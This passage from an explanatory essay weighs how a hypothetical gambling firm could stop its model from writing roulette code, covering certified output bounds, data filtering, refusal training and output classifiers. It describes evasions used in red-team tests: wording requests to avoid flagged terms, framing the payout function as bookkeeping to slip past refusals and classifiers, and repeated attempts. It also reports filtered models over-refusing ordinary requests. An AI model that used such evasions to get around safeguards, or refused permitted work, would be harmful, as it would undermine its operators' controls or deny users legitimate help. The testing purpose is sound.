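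The other problem affects the method of combining two models, where k varies with the prompt. Cohen constructs a model that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a user enters that description. For that prompt, the two models disagree so completely that the limit on k becomes meaningless. These are artificial worst cases, and Cohen accepts that the definition may provide useful protection in many ordinary settings.

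There are also legal and practical objections. Cohen reports that the legal scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Bogen and colleagues add that it is very hard to be sure a comparison model was trained without a work, because other files may contain copies or adaptations of it.

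Cohen's alternative fixes the problem with repeated prompts by considering everything a user does with a model. It requires that if a user would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it, the user must also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. But the standard is still what would have happened without the work, so it would not help the gambling firm either.

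### Methods that limit the output itself

The firm needs a limit that applies whatever the cause of the output. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, define one. A system M is certified at level ε if, for every prompt x and every forbidden response y,

M(y | x) ≤ ε.

A service that handles 10 requests per second receives about 315 million a year. If ε is one in a billion, any particular forbidden response would appear less than once every three years on average, even if every user were trying to produce it.

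Their method, called VALID, adds a small guide model trained from scratch on permitted text only. It works as follows:

1. The main model L writes a response y to the prompt x.
2. The guide model G calculates the probability of y without seeing the prompt.
3. The system returns y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is an allowance per token that the developer chooses.
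4. Otherwise, L tries again. After T rejected responses, the system declines the request.

An accepted response has L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), and L has at most T chances to produce it. Therefore

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt, so the limit also holds for jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. The method still relies on excluding forbidden text, but only from the guide model's training data. The guide model gives such text a low probability because it has never trained on any.

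Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects, including medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted responses, the limit was below 1 in 10 billion for 95% of the off-topic samples. Tighter certificates made the system less useful. The medical model scored 73.4% on a standard test without the check, 66.7% when certified at 1 in 100,000, and 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

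The method assumes that the guide model assigns a low probability to forbidden text, which is doubtful for gambling software. The `settle` function looks like bookkeeping code, which the guide would have trained on. If G gives the function's tokens a typical probability of 1/2 and k is 2, the factor 2ᵏᴺ grows faster than G(y) shrinks, and the limit rises above 1.

The certificate also covers each response separately. The `settle` function contains six names that a programmer could change, and with 100 choices for each there are 10¹² versions. Even if the limit for each version were 1 in 10 billion, the limits would add up to 100, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the chance of getting some version. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that calculating a limit for all forbidden responses together is impractical, and test a finite sample instead.

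The system also makes errors because the guide model has no access to the prompt. "Once a year" is an acceptable answer to a question about tax reports, but the system might also accept it as an answer to how often someone should shower. Like other outer filters, the check protects only a model that the developer hosts.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to each token as the model writes. It combines a strong model trained on everything with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. The combined probabilities stay as close as possible to the strong model's without diverging from the small model's by more than a set amount. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. This limits divergence only on average, so a single output can exceed the limit.

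One test paired a strong model of 70 billion parameters with a safe model of 1.8 billion. At settings that brought copying at least three-quarters of the way down from the strong model's level to the safe model's, web searches supported 53% of the claims in the pair's biographies, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. The pair ran about 10% slower than the strong model alone.

He and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could enforce restrictions on subjects. For the gambling firm, the small model would be trained on filtered code. If that model can already write `settle` from a description, keeping another model close to it prevents very little.

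### A test plan for the gambling firm

Without a useful mathematical limit, the firm has to rely on tests. It should first write down exactly what it claims. If it claims that the model cannot write a working roulette game, a single working game disproves the claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Tests can support the weaker claim that the model writes such games less often than an unfiltered model would.

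| Test | Gambling example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| With-and-without comparison | Train a second model in the same way on unfiltered data | How much of the result is due to the filter |
| Requests that avoid the listed words | Ask for "ruleta", or a game with a numbered wheel and a croupier | Whether the model fails only when it meets certain words |
| Tasks that need the skill but not the vocabulary | Describe each step of `settle` as if it were bookkeeping | Whether the model can combine the permitted parts |
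| Relevant text supplied | Put the rules or an existing game in the prompt, or provide a search tool | Whether the model can use what it did not learn |
| Many attempts | Let the model try each task 50 times and run every program | What a persistent user can get |

The firm should compare more than one pair of models if it can afford to. Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same prompt, so a small gap may be due to chance. A third model, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, would show whether a loss of ability comes from removing gambling material or just from having less data. The firm should also ask all the models to write raffle and bookkeeping software, to find out what the filter has damaged.

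Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for these tasks. Bogen and colleagues note that the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge does not cover open-ended work with information the user supplies. In the firm's case, such questions would also test knowledge of roulette rather than the ability to program it.

The number of attempts can change the result completely. If a model succeeds on each try with probability p, independently of the other tries, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

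1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Suppose the unfiltered model succeeds on 20% of single tries. The filter has then cut the single-try success rate by three-quarters, but it has cut the chance of at least one success in 50 tries only from almost 100% to 92%. Repeated attempts are especially useful for code, because a user can run each program and see whether it works.

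Real attempts are often not independent. A 5% average could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. It would then still solve only 5% of the tasks if given 50 tries at each. The firm should therefore publish the results for each task as well as the average.

If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, a rate of 3% remains possible, and at that rate a user who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the result would apply only to requests like those it had tested. If the firm plans to publish the weights, it should repeat the tests after training the model further on gambling code.

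### Whether a model must know a topic to refuse it

Research on toxic language also supports Lee and colleagues' argument that a model refuses more accurately when it knows a topic. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it, even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on that task.

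Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of fairly clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. As that share grew, the models wrote more toxic text but also became better at detecting it.

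The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads (small components that combine information from different tokens) as the models wrote. With steering, toxicity fell and then rose as the share of 4chan posts in the training data increased, so a moderate share led to less toxic output than none. Li and colleagues think that a model's representation of a rare concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing it also damages other abilities, and that more examples make the representation more distinct.

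Rathi and Radford expected the same problem with medicine but found the opposite for one of their methods. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

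Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. Medical terms are rare or absent in its training data, so they stand out. Toxic language consists largely of words that also appear in harmless training text, so recognising it requires understanding how people use those words. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, although the medical result comes from one subject and one size of model.

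Another test supports this explanation. The filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If this carries over to gambling, the firm could teach a filtered model to refuse anything that mentions roulette, but would have trouble teaching it to make exceptions for harmless requests.

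Code with neutral names is more like toxic language than like medicine. A request for `settle` that describes only random numbers and balances contains nothing unfamiliar that would lead the model to refuse it. Teaching refusals also puts some of the topic back into the training data, even if the files the firm removed stay out, because the model has to train on requests that mention it.

### Combining exclusion with refusals and output checks

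These results favour combining exclusion with refusal training, but only after testing the two together. A firm that filters whole documents could end up with a model that refuses ordinary programming tasks. The firm should measure how often the model refuses requests about raffles and bookkeeping as well as casinos, and include requests that never name the topic.

An output check can then examine the finished program, however the customer worded the request. The check needs the knowledge that the firm removed from the model. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to learn what Spiderman looks like before it can block pictures of him. The firm could train a separate classifier on the deleted gambling files and keep it on its own servers. The classifier should see the whole conversation, because the `settle` function alone is hard to distinguish from bookkeeping code. Rathi and Radford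 expect that advanced filtered models will have to reason at length about a missing subject, which would give a classifier more text to examine.

Suppose the filtered model writes a working game on 5% of tries and the output check misses one such game in ten. If the two failures are independent, a working game gets through on 0.5% of tries, and the chance of getting at least one in 50 tries falls from 92% to 22%. The check would also block about nine working games for every one it missed, so the firm could notice what a customer was doing and suspend the account.

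However, the failures may well occur together, because a neutral description can get past both the model's refusals and the classifier. If the classifier misses nearly all programs described this way, the chance over 50 tries stays close to 92%. The firm should therefore test the complete system, with every safeguard switched on, rather than multiply error rates it measured separately.
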